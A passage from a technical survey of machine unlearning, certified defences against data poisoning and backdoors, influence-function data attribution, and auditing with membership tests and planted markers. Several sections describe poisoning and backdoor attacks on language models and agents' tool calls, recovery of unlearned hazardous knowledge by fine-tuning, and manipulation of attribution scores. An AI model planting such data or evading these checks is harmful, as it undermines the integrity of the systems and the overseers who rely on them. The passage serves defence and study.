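Certified unlearning guarantees only that the new model is close to one trained without the data, and such a model may still produce similar outputs for other reasons. For some requests, this is what the data's owner wants. Bogen and colleagues themselves say that if the complaint is that a company used someone's data without consent, removing the data might be enough, even if the model can still make inferences about that person from data it has permission to use. Removal also suits cases where a licence to use the data has expired. A patient who wants a diagnosis kept secret also needs the model's outputs suppressed, and a government worried about weapons instructions may care only about suppression.

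The reply is weaker on what belongs in F. The guarantee covers only the examples in F, and Bogen and colleagues describe how hard it is to compile such a list. Someone who withdraws their photographs may also appear in relatives' family pictures or in the background of a stranger's. An author's work may survive in quotations and unauthorised copies. This also limits unlearning as evidence in court. A company accused of copying might retrain without the plaintiff's work, show that the model still produces a similar image, and argue that the original had no effect. The comparison proves very little if another copy of the work stayed in the data.

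### Unlearning in large language models

Certified results for language models are much more limited. Guo and colleagues certified removal from a classifier that judged film reviews using features from RoBERTa, a frozen public language model. They did not certify removal from RoBERTa itself. Most methods for models that generate text have no proof. Some fine-tune the model to give the removed text a lower probability or to answer "I don't know", and others only add instructions to the prompt. Bogen and colleagues class most of these methods as suppression, since the information may still be in the weights.

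Tests support that description. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) trained Llama 2 on a benchmark of questions about invented authors, made it unlearn some of them, and then fine-tuned it on the forgotten questions again. With three common unlearning methods, the model quickly recovered the answers. The paper's own method slowed the recovery but still fell short of a model retrained without the questions. Recovering forgotten information does not always require new training data. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested four unlearning methods based on fine-tuning, using adversarial prompts and questions in other languages. It concluded that good results on ordinary questions do not show that a model will resist deliberate attempts to recover the information. In Jin and colleagues' experiments on hazardous biology, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions undid most of the unlearning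 achieved by the best conventional method.

Cianfarani and Cohen wrote in October 2026 that unlearning methods were still unsuitable for large-scale deployment. Sharding would give an exact guarantee for a model of any size, but only if the developer divided the data before training. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can add sharding to an existing model like Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters.

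## Certificates computed for one training run

Certified unlearning alters a model after an owner withdraws data, but a developer can calculate beforehand how different the model could have been if some of the training data had changed. The calculation starts from the dataset the developer used and a limit on the changes, such as replacing any one record. It then bounds every model that training could have produced within that limit. If all those models give the same answer to a query, the developer has a certificate that no permitted change could have altered that answer.

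### One dataset or every dataset

In the one-weight model, suppose the four values must lie between 0 and 12 and an attacker may replace any one of them. Replacing 12 with 0 lowers w from 6 to 3, and replacing 2 with 12 raises it to 8.5, so every possible w lies between 3 and 8.5. If the system only tells users whether w is above 2.5, the answer is "yes" whatever the attacker does, so the system doesn't need to add noise. Differential privacy would still require noise, because its guarantee must also cover datasets whose mean is close to 2.5.

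For integrity, a guarantee about one dataset is often enough, because someone who suspects that a planted record changed an answer cares only about the dataset in use.

Whether a certificate exists can itself reveal confidential data. Suppose the system answers only when it has a certificate. If B supplies b, the worst change replaces C's 12 with 0, which makes w = (6 + b) / 4. This is above 2.5 only if b is more than 4. Users can therefore tell whether B's value is above 4 by whether they receive an answer, although the correct answer is "yes" in both cases.

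### Abstract Gradient Training

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, compute such bounds for neural networks. They assume that the order of the data, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate stay fixed. The developer chooses a number n and one of three kinds of change: removing up to n examples, replacing up to n with anything, or altering up to n by a limited amount.

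The method then tracks a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Both begin at the weight's starting value, and each training step updates them:

1. For each example in the batch, calculate the lowest and highest gradient that any weights within the current limits could produce.
2. Find the lowest and highest possible average gradient, assuming the worst n changes to the batch.
3. Multiply the highest average by the learning rate and subtract it from the weight's lower limit. Do the same with the lowest average and the upper limit.

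In the earlier batch of three documents, the weight was 0.5, the learning rate was 0.01, and the gradients were 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. If one document may be missing, the average gradient is highest without the second document (0.35) and lowest without the first (0.1). The new weight therefore lies between 0.4965 and 0.499, and the actual run gives 0.498.

For replacements, the developer also has to clip gradients during training, as in DP-SGD. If gradients are clipped to between −0.5 and 0.5, replacing one document can move the average to anywhere from −0.1 to 0.4, and the weight to anywhere from 0.496 to 0.501.

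After the last step, the method runs a query through the network using the final range of every weight. This gives a range of scores for each label. If the predicted label's lowest score is at least as high as every other label's highest score, no permitted change could have altered the prediction.

The method is sound because the ranges contain every model that training could have reached. They also contain many unreachable models, partly because the method picks the worst n examples separately for each weight, even though removing an example affects all the weights at once.

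### How quickly the bounds loosen

The range for a weight can stay the same or widen at each step, but never narrow. In the one-weight model, the slope of the loss is 2 × (w − mean), so each step moves w towards the mean, and two runs that start from different weights move closer together on the same data. The ranges don't reflect this because the method treats a weight and its gradient as unrelated. It subtracts the gradient for the highest possible weight from the lowest possible weight, which moves the limits apart.

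Suppose one of the four values may be missing, so the mean lies between 4 and 7.33. With a learning rate of 0.1, the range of possible values of w grows as follows:

| Steps | True width of the range | Width the method computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 17 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 124 |

A more exact method describes the whole training run as one optimisation problem. Sosnin and colleagues tried both methods on a model with 10 weights, 128 data points and 14 training steps, allowing one label to be wrong. The simple ranges had a total width of 340 and took 2 seconds to compute. The more exact method reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes.

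The larger experiments use only the simple ranges, and their training runs are short:

| Task | What the developers train | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use, 2 million records | A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons | 1 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | A linear model with 32 inputs | 3, each a single step |
| Retinal scans | The final dense layer of a small image network | 2 |
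| Steering a car from camera images | The dense layers of an image network | 2 |

Larger networks and higher learning rates loosened the bounds, while larger batches tightened them because a given number of changed examples made up a smaller share of each batch. For the retinal scans, each batch contained 3,000 images of a condition that was new to the network. If about 600 of these could be mislabeled, the method could no longer prove that fine-tuning had made the network more accurate.

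Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues say in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) that these bounds can become useless within a few training steps, especially when there are more than two labels.

### Poisoning, unlearning and privacy

The same calculation provides three kinds of certificate, including one for poisoning and one for unlearning. The developer computes the ranges for replaced or altered examples in the case of poisoning, and for removed examples in the case of unlearning. If a prediction is stable for up to n removals, retraining without those examples would give the same prediction, so the developer could keep using the old model for that query until more than n examples must be removed. The certificate covers the prediction but doesn't remove the examples' influence from the weights.

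For privacy, the developer adds noise to the network's output, using less for answers that are more stable. The amount depends on a measure called smooth sensitivity, designed so that changing one example changes the noise only slightly. This prevents the kind of leak in the example about B's value. If a yes-or-no answer is stable for n replacements, then

noise scale = 6 × e^(−βn) / ε

where β can be as large as ε/6. At ε = 2, an answer with no certificate needs noise of scale 3, while an answer that is stable for 15 replacements needs a scale of only 0.02. In tests on synthetic data, retinal scans and film reviews, this method kept almost all of the network's accuracy at values of ε up to ten times smaller than worst-case noise would allow.

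### Labels that no single example can change

In *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) look for inputs whose label would stay the same if any one training example were missing. They use individual differential privacy, which requires the same inequality as ordinary differential privacy, but only between the dataset in use and its neighbours. The system can return the labels of these inputs without noise, even at ε = 0.

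The direct way to check an input is to run it through every network, which took 25 seconds per query on average. The LUCID system instead calculates in advance the confidence required for a network's label to be safe, where confidence is the gap between the predicted label's score and the next highest score.

1. Train one network on the full dataset, then train another for each example with that example left out. Use the same random seed every time.
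2. For each label, find the highest confidence at which the full network could assign it to some input while one of the other networks disagrees.
3. When a user submits an input, return the predicted label if its confidence is above that level. Otherwise pick a label at random, favouring the predicted one more when ε is larger.

The second step covers every possible input. In a test with an eight-hour limit, comparing the networks one at a time got through fewer than 5% of them. LUCID therefore groups similar networks and gives each weight a range that covers the whole group. If the result for a group is too loose, LUCID splits the group and tries again.

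Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested LUCID on four two-label tasks: detecting hidden cryptocurrency mining, Twitter spam, high incomes and credit card defaults. The fully connected networks had two hidden layers of 50 or 100 neurons, or four of 30, and some tests used a small convolutional network. At ε = 0, average accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. At ε = 1, it fell by 1.1 points, compared with 14.3 for DP-SGD and 2.7 for another private training method. Those two methods protect every possible dataset, which is harder. Finding the safe confidence levels took an average of 4.8 hours on a server with 128 processor cores and eight high-end graphics processors.

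LUCID checks only what happens when one example is missing, so it has the same limitation as the leave-one-out test for owner B. It does not cover a replaced example or an owner who supplied many examples. The confidence levels also depend on the training data, but the guarantee assumes they are fixed. A user who worked out where the answers start to become random might learn something that ε does not measure.

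### Partitions that vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains certificates by changing how the developer trains. Like sharded retraining, it trains a separate classifier on each part of the data and returns the label with the most votes. Each example's content determines which part it goes into, so a planted example can't move any others. Training is also deterministic, so adding or removing one example changes at most one vote.

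Suppose ten classifiers vote on a picture, with seven votes for "cat", two for "dog" and one for "horse". If an attacker turns one vote from cat to dog, the lead falls from five to three. A second changed vote leaves cat ahead by five to four, and a third puts dog ahead. The label is therefore certified against any two insertions or deletions. In general,

certified changes = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2, rounded down

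with 1 subtracted from the lead first if the runner-up would win a tie. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new content may belong in a different part.

This is integrity noninterference for one query and a limited number of poisoned examples, in this case two. The label stays the same whatever the attacker puts in them. If two examples in the dataset were already poisoned, the label would have been the same without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the guarantee also covers backdoors, in which a hidden pattern in the input triggers the attack, provided the pattern would not work without poisoned training data.

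Levine and Feizi measured how many insertions or deletions at least half of the test images could withstand while keeping a correct label:

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy with no attack | Certified changes for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none, as most labels were wrong |

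More parts allow a larger lead, but each classifier then has less data. With 3,000 parts, each MNIST classifier trained on about 20 images and was right only half the time. If attackers can change labels but not images, all the classifiers can safely learn visual features from the whole dataset. Under this assumption, with 1,000 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.0%, and the predictions for half the images could withstand 392 wrong labels.

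*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later tightened the guarantee by using each example in several classifiers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is true, both voting methods come within a constant factor of that limit when they use the most data-efficient classifiers.

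Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculate how many wrong labels it takes to change each classifier's vote, rather than assuming that one is enough. If every classifier in the cat example needed at least four wrong labels before it switched, the attacker would need at least 12 to change the result, not three. On CIFAR-10, their method with 10 parts certified against up to 26.5% more wrong labels than the older rule did with 1,000. However, their exact calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks and covers only wrong labels.

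### Voting on generated text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies voting to language models. Separately trained models vote on each token. If poisoning changes one token, every later vote is based on different text, so a certificate for a later token is valid only if the earlier tokens are also secure.

A certificate can guarantee stability, which means that no token changes, or validity, which means that an attacker cannot cause a particular harmful output. An answer can be valid without being stable. Suppose ten models split their votes 4, 3 and 3 among three harmless words. One poisoned example can change which harmless word wins, but a harmful word needs four changed votes to win outright, because with three it can only tie.

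Ghitu and Wicker certified that an agent's tool calls remain valid when an attacker can change up to 0.5% of the training data. For models trained on human preferences, they certified stability over eight tokens. In tests with real backdoor attacks, voting reduced their success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Running many models for every token is slow. Training only part of each model makes this faster but weakens the guarantee.

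### The distance to noninterference and to large models

A voting certificate comes close to integrity noninterference for one query and a small security domain. If a domain contains 100 examples, a certificate for 200 changes covers replacing them with any other 100. But noninterference must hold however large the domain grows, for every query and every version of the permitted data. LUCID covers every query, but only for one missing example. Abstract Gradient Training can cover larger changes, but its ranges must stay narrow until training ends.

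The main obstacle for Abstract Gradient Training is the number of steps. In the one-weight example, the computed range grew by at least 20% per step, and pretraining the smaller Olmo 3 model took more than a million steps. LUCID would need a separate training run for every example, so even a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples would require training 100,001 networks. The solver's work can also grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

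Voting has no such difficulty with long training runs, but protection against 250 planted documents requires at least 500 models. With 500, the models would all have to agree on the answer, and the system would have to break ties in favour of that answer. If a developer divided Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion training tokens among 500 models, each model would train on about 12 billion. At 7 billion parameters each, the models would take up 7 terabytes, and every query would have to run through all of them. Voting is more practical for fine-tuning, where the models can share a base model, but the certificate then doesn't cover poisoning in the base model's training data.

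## Influence functions: estimating which examples mattered

An influence function estimates how removing or reweighting a training example would change a model, without retraining it. Researchers can use it to rank training examples by their estimated effect on one answer. A certificate can show that no small change to the training data would have altered the answer, but it doesn't identify which examples influenced it. Influence functions also run on models far too large for the certificates, but their estimates usually have no bound on their error.

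### Removing one example

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied them to neural networks. The derivation has three steps:

1. Give one example slightly more weight. Training normally minimises the average loss L(w) over n examples. Minimise L(w) + ε × ℓ(w) instead, where ℓ is the loss on the chosen example and ε is a small number. Each example already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε = −1/n removes this one.
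2. Work out how far the best weight moves. The extra term adds a slope of ε × g, where g is the example's gradient. The weight moves until the slope of L cancels this addition. If L has curvature H, its slope changes by H for each unit of movement, so the weight moves by −ε × g / H.
3. Multiply this movement by the gradient of the loss on the query. The result is the estimated change in the model's loss on that query.

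For a removal, this gives

change in query loss ≈ (query gradient × example gradient) / (n × H)

In the one-weight model, w is 6, n is 4 and H is 2. The gradient for C's 12 is 2 × (6 − 12) = −12, so removing it should move w by −12 / (4 × 2) = −1.5, to 4.5. Retraining without it gives 4. Suppose the correct answer to a query is 3. The loss on that query is (6 − 3)² = 9 and its gradient is 6, so the estimated change in loss is 6 × (−1.5) = −9. The true change is −8, because retraining lowers the loss to (4 − 3)² = 1.

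| Value removed | Estimated w | w after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A's 2 | 7 | 7.33 |
| A's 4 | 6.5 | 6.67 |
| B's 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C's 12 | 4.5 | 4 |

The estimate for C is too small because it assumes w keeps moving at its initial rate. As C's value loses weight, the other three make up more of the total and w moves faster. For a mean, the true change is n / (n − 1) times the estimate, so with a million values the error would be about one part in a million. Guo and colleagues' Newton step reached 4 exactly because it used the slope and curvature of the remaining data. An influence function uses the curvature of the full dataset, so the same value of H can be used for every example.

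The estimate of zero for B is correct for deleting B's example, but it doesn't measure the effect of replacing it. B could have moved w to 7 by supplying 10 instead. Koh and Liang also give a formula for estimating the effect of replacing one example with another, but it requires choosing a specific replacement first, whereas noninterference covers all possible replacements.

### Approximating the Hessian

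In a network with p weights, H is the Hessian, a p × p matrix. Each entry measures how fast the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. Dividing by H becomes multiplying by its inverse, which takes on the order of p³ operations to compute.

Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by looking, for each query, for the list of numbers s that gives the query's gradient when multiplied by the Hessian. They can approximate s by multiplying the Hessian by trial lists, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. They can then compute any training example's influence with one more multiplication, between s and that example's gradient.

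Methods for large language models mostly simplify the Hessian itself. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC treat each layer separately and build that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. TrackStar compresses the gradients, then estimates the curvature from the compressed gradients. The simplest method, gradient similarity, leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a local minimum of the loss. Developers usually stop before that point, so researchers add a damping term to the curvature, as in the adapted Newton step for unlearning.

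### What the estimates measure in deep networks

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with the effects of actually removing a training example. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small neural network, they removed the example and continued training from the finished weights instead of retraining from scratch.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for small networks, often wrong for deep and wide ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Accuracy also depended on the network's design, the training settings and the choice of test image.

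Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining to three causes. Retraining starts from random weights and may reach a different solution, whereas the estimate describes small changes around the finished weights. Damping makes those estimated changes even smaller. If the original training stopped early, a second run that trains for longer also changes the model for reasons unrelated to the missing example. Errors from assuming a constant rate of change and from approximating the Hessian mattered much less.

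The estimates match another quantity, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function, much more closely than they match full retraining. This quantity is the result of adjusting the finished network to do worse on the chosen example, with penalties for changing its weights or its other predictions. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. For five networks tested on handwritten digits, the estimates' rank correlation was between −0.08 and 0.12 with full retraining, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response function.

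Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually have in mind. This finding gives good support for using them to find mislabelled examples. It gives weaker support for using them to estimate how the model would have behaved without an owner's work, because that depends on the counterfactual training run.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) carried out the largest early application in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, using EK-FAC on language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They checked the estimates only against the proximal Bregman response function, not against retrained models. They also caution that their results concern pretrained models and so do not explain why the final assistant gave one response instead of another.

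### Following the whole training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the assumption about valleys by differentiating the training run. It treats training as one long calculation from the weight given to each training example to the final loss on a query. The method works backwards through every step to find exactly how fast that loss would change if an example's weight changed slightly. The model's initial parameters, the order of the data and all other random choices stay fixed, so the result applies to one particular model, not to the average of many runs.

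Researchers usually check such estimates by removing a random part of the training data, often 1%, and retraining. They repeat this hundreds of times with different parts removed, then calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses for each query. For an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and earlier methods about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model of about 2 billion parameters fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance.

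Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, found a similar gap when they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared four methods against 400 retrained models:

| Method | What it uses | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few saved stages of training | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final weights | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final weights, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

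Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for, which is about 97% for MAGIC and 7% for EK-FAC.

Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so tracing one answer from a pretrained model would take as much as several pretraining runs. MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a predictable effect, and many standard training procedures are not. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest remedy is to leave the first few hundred steps out of the analysis, but this leaves the influence of the data in those steps unmeasured. The estimates also become less accurate as more data is removed, because the method still extrapolates along a straight line, as in the estimate of 4.5 for C.

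In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed for many queries by measuring combinations of queries and estimating the individual results from those measurements. They fine-tuned a language model with 92 million parameters on 2,048 examples and examined 500 queries. A separate backward pass for each query gave a correlation above 0.99. The correlation fell to 0.55 with 100 passes and to 0.39 with 50.

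The choice of optimizer also affects accuracy. Most estimates that follow a training run assume plain gradient steps, but developers nearly always use AdamW, which rescales gradients using earlier ones. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this when predicting the effect of leaving one example out of one step. For GPT-2, the correction raised the correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. For Llama 3.2-1B, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. Errors also build up over the steps after the removal, so estimates are probably less reliable for documents seen early in pretraining.

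*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) offers something closer to a guarantee by replacing the straight line with a curve. In the one-weight model, the straight-line estimate of w after removing C is 4.5. Adding a term for how the rate changes gives 4.125, and one more term gives 4.03. Gunn's method estimates such terms during training from derivatives in random directions, before anyone has chosen a query or an example to remove. The developer can make the error as small as they like, but halving it roughly quadruples the computation and storage. The proof requires the terms to shrink quickly. Gunn calls this condition stability and has tested it only on microgpt, a minimal language model.

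Speed is no longer the main obstacle for the methods that need less compute. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several of them on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four GPUs. Those runs measured speed, not accuracy, and each covered about 260,000 tokens (512 sequences of 512). Olmo 3's pretraining data is more than 20 million times larger. Nobody can retrain a 110-billion-parameter model hundreds of times to check the estimates, so the strong correlations with retraining results all come from small models or from fine-tuning.

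Even a perfect influence estimate would miss the implicit flows in training, because it assumes that the example's weight is set to zero while the batches, filters and learning rate stay unchanged.

### Matching text

Some tools search the training data for text that resembles the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) describes one from the Allen Institute for AI that searches trillions of tokens. It looks for the longest passages in a response that also occur word for word in the training data. A sorted index makes the search fast, as alphabetical order does in a dictionary. The tool then uses BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query, to rank the documents it finds.

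This is reliable evidence that a passage occurs in the training data, but the model might have written the same words without that document. In the one-weight model, the output 6 matches B's value, but removing B's value changes nothing. Removing C's value, 12, has the largest effect, even though it is far from the output. In language models, a common phrase may likewise occur in thousands of documents, none of which was necessary for the model to produce it. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, number sequences passed on a preference for owls without mentioning owls.

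Exact matching also fails when someone disguises a copy. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in copied code leaves only short matching fragments, which many files share. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below another tool for how highly it ranked the true source.

Researchers test attribution methods for both causation and resemblance. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes tests of whether a method predicts the outputs of retrained models from tests of whether it ranks known supporting examples first. A method can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

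In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) combined influence functions with retraining. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical pattern or support a certain fact. For the test questions that only the model trained on all the data got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. To isolate the pattern or fact, they ranked sentences by how much more each influenced the correct answer than a wrong one.

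The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the same pattern. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was at most 30%, while BM25 found the right sentences every time. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France, and BM25 did worse than the best influence method.

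A high-ranked sentence that lacks the pattern may still have mattered, since "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". A model also often learned a fact even when the researchers removed the sentences that stated it. Of 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model had learned roughly 660, and only 261 of those were missing from the model trained without the supporting sentences. The two models saw their data in different orders, so chance may explain some of the missing facts.

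### Why a low score is not a guarantee

A low influence score does not prove that a source did not matter. Noninterference would prove it, but a score covers only one query, one dataset and a small change in one example's weight. A document planted to affect the model only when a prompt contains a particular phrase could have almost no influence on ordinary queries. A high average correlation does little to rule out such a document, because it is measured by removing random examples, and an attacker's documents are not a random sample.

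Adding the scores of individual examples also doesn't reliably give the effect of removing them together. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that the standard method estimates a group's influence by adding the influences of its members. In the one-weight model, this method estimates that removing both of A's values would put w at 7.5, but retraining gives 9. Even an example with a score of zero can matter once another is removed. B's score is zero, so the estimate for w is 4.5 whether C is removed alone or with B, but retraining gives 4 without C and 3 without both.

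Duplicates cause the same error in real data. If two owners hold copies of an article, removing either copy alone may change the model very little, so both owners receive low scores even though removing both copies would change it. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) constructs a case in which a group's influence is exponentially larger than the sum of its members' influences. Gunn objects that in practice people often want to remove closely related examples, such as all of an artist's work, and that adding up scores may be least reliable for such groups.

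People may also have reasons to manipulate the scores, especially if developers use them to set payments to data owners. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, showed that an adversary can systematically tamper with the influence scores of simple classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024) describes how data owners could alter their data to increase their payments. One attack, which needs only the model's predictions, exploits the fact that unusual examples tend to receive high scores, and it raised payments by 185% to 643%.

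More accurate scores would not fully solve this problem. If C supplied 120 instead of 12, w would rise to 33 and the estimated effect of removing C would grow from 1.5 to 21.75. C really would have more influence, but only because it made the mean less representative of the other owners' data. The choice of method also leaves room for manipulation. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about the data.

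### What a ranking is good for

For an ordinary jointly trained model, taint tracking marks every training document as a source of an answer, and differential privacy doesn't identify sources at all. Influence functions rank documents by their estimated effect on the answer. Even an imperfect ranking can help someone investigating a harmful answer decide which of a billion documents to check first.

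Quirke and colleagues tested this use on a model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from a collection of hazardous biology text, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on the model's loss on a biology test. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised that loss by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. They also describe a study that used their software to find the fine-tuning data behind misaligned answers. Filtering out that data reduced the misalignment at least as much as filtering with a leading classifier of harmful text.

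In the biology test, the evidence came from the retraining, and the scores only determined what to remove. An investigator can use even a weak method this way, because a failed test uses some computation but does not lead to a false conclusion. The test can confirm that the highest-ranked documents mattered, but it cannot show that the low-ranked ones did not. Weak scores may also waste a lot of retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes recent findings that influence estimates in large language models can correspond only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

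Influence scores are harder to use for paying data owners, because small errors in a ranking can move money from one owner to another. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) averages the influence scores of a source's documents, but uses the average as only one of several signals, alongside retraining a small model without that source. Averaging also ignores quantity, so a publisher with a million mildly useful articles could score below a publisher with one very useful article.

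Lack of access limits all these uses. MAGIC and SOURCE require checkpoints saved during training, but developers of open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final weights. Quirke and colleagues note that outsiders can therefore apply the two methods only to fine-tuning they have done themselves. To estimate which pretraining examples mattered in such a model, outsiders would need a copy of the data and would have to use the methods with the lowest correlations.

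## What an auditor can check

Suppose a newspaper suspects that its archive influenced a language model, and the developer denies it. An auditor deciding who is right may have only the model's answers, a copy of its weights, or the developer's training records.

### Membership tests

A membership test is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to distinguish the first model's predictions on its training data from its predictions on other data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes a simpler test. Training lowers a model's loss on the training examples, so the test classifies a text as part of the training set if the model's loss on it is below some threshold.

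A text can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict. An accusation that a model trained on the text therefore needs a false-positive rate, which is how often the test would flag the text if the model had trained without it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot calculate this rate for a large commercial model because they lack the data and computing power to retrain it without the text.

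One way researchers have tried to check whether a model trained on certain articles is to compare how well it predicts them with how well it predicts articles published after the developer collected the training data. But newer articles mention newer events, so the model may predict them less accurately even if it never trained on the older ones.

Using similar texts for comparison does not fully solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text on which a model that was not trained on it has a loss of 0 in half of training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on every comparison text is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag the text in half of these runs, but the comparison texts would suggest that the test never wrongly flags a text.

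Another substitute is an author's unpublished drafts. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name by flipping a coin between "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne", and a developer removed every excerpt of the books from a model's training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because its training data includes reviews, encyclopaedia entries and fan pages about Harry Potter. The books influenced the model through these pages, but this influence does not count as interference if the pages belong to separate domains that stay fixed.

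### Planted marker texts

An owner can create a valid comparison by planting a marker before training. The owner draws one text at random from a list of equally likely candidates, publishes it and keeps the others secret. For example, a news site could hide a random string in an article's HTML, where a crawler would collect it but readers would not see it and so would not quote it elsewhere. After the model's release, the auditor ranks all the candidates by the model's loss, from lowest to highest.

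If the marker had no influence, the ranking would not depend on which candidate the owner drew. With 1,000 candidates, only one can come first, and the chance that the owner happened to draw that one is 1 in 1,000. In general, with N candidates,

chance that the marker ranks in the first k without influence ≤ k / N

This calculation requires no retraining and no knowledge of the rest of the training data. However, 1 in 1,000 is the chance that the marker would rank first if it had not influenced the model, not the chance that the developer is innocent. If the owner tested 1,000 models that were never trained on the marker, it would rank first in about one of them. Planting more markers strengthens the evidence, because two markers drawn independently from separate lists of 1,000 would both rank first by chance only one time in a million.

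The test is a randomised version of the comparison that defines noninterference. The owner randomises an input before training and accepts a small risk of error, so the test avoids the limit that Tschantz and colleagues proved for analysts who can only query a running system. If the model satisfied noninterference for the owner's data, its losses would be independent of the random choice, so a first-place rank is strong evidence against noninterference.

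A poor rank doesn't establish noninterference. The developer's software may have removed the marker but kept the article, or the model may have learned the marker too weakly to change the ranking. Even if the marker had no effect, the owner has only tested replacing one random string with another. For example, in the one-weight model with w rounded to the nearest ten, B could draw any marker from 6, 7, 8 and 9 without changing the output, but supplying 100 would change it.

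Owners can also watermark a text by spreading a random signal through all of it. The owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two lists, then rewrites the text to favour words from one. A model trained on the text uses those words slightly more often, and the auditor calculates how likely that excess would be by chance. According to Zhang and colleagues, this can work when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) proves a limit on the false-positive rate of its version. In tests on four base models, the method detected watermarked data used in fine-tuning, even after light editing or when only part of the dataset was used.

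### Completing a text that was removed

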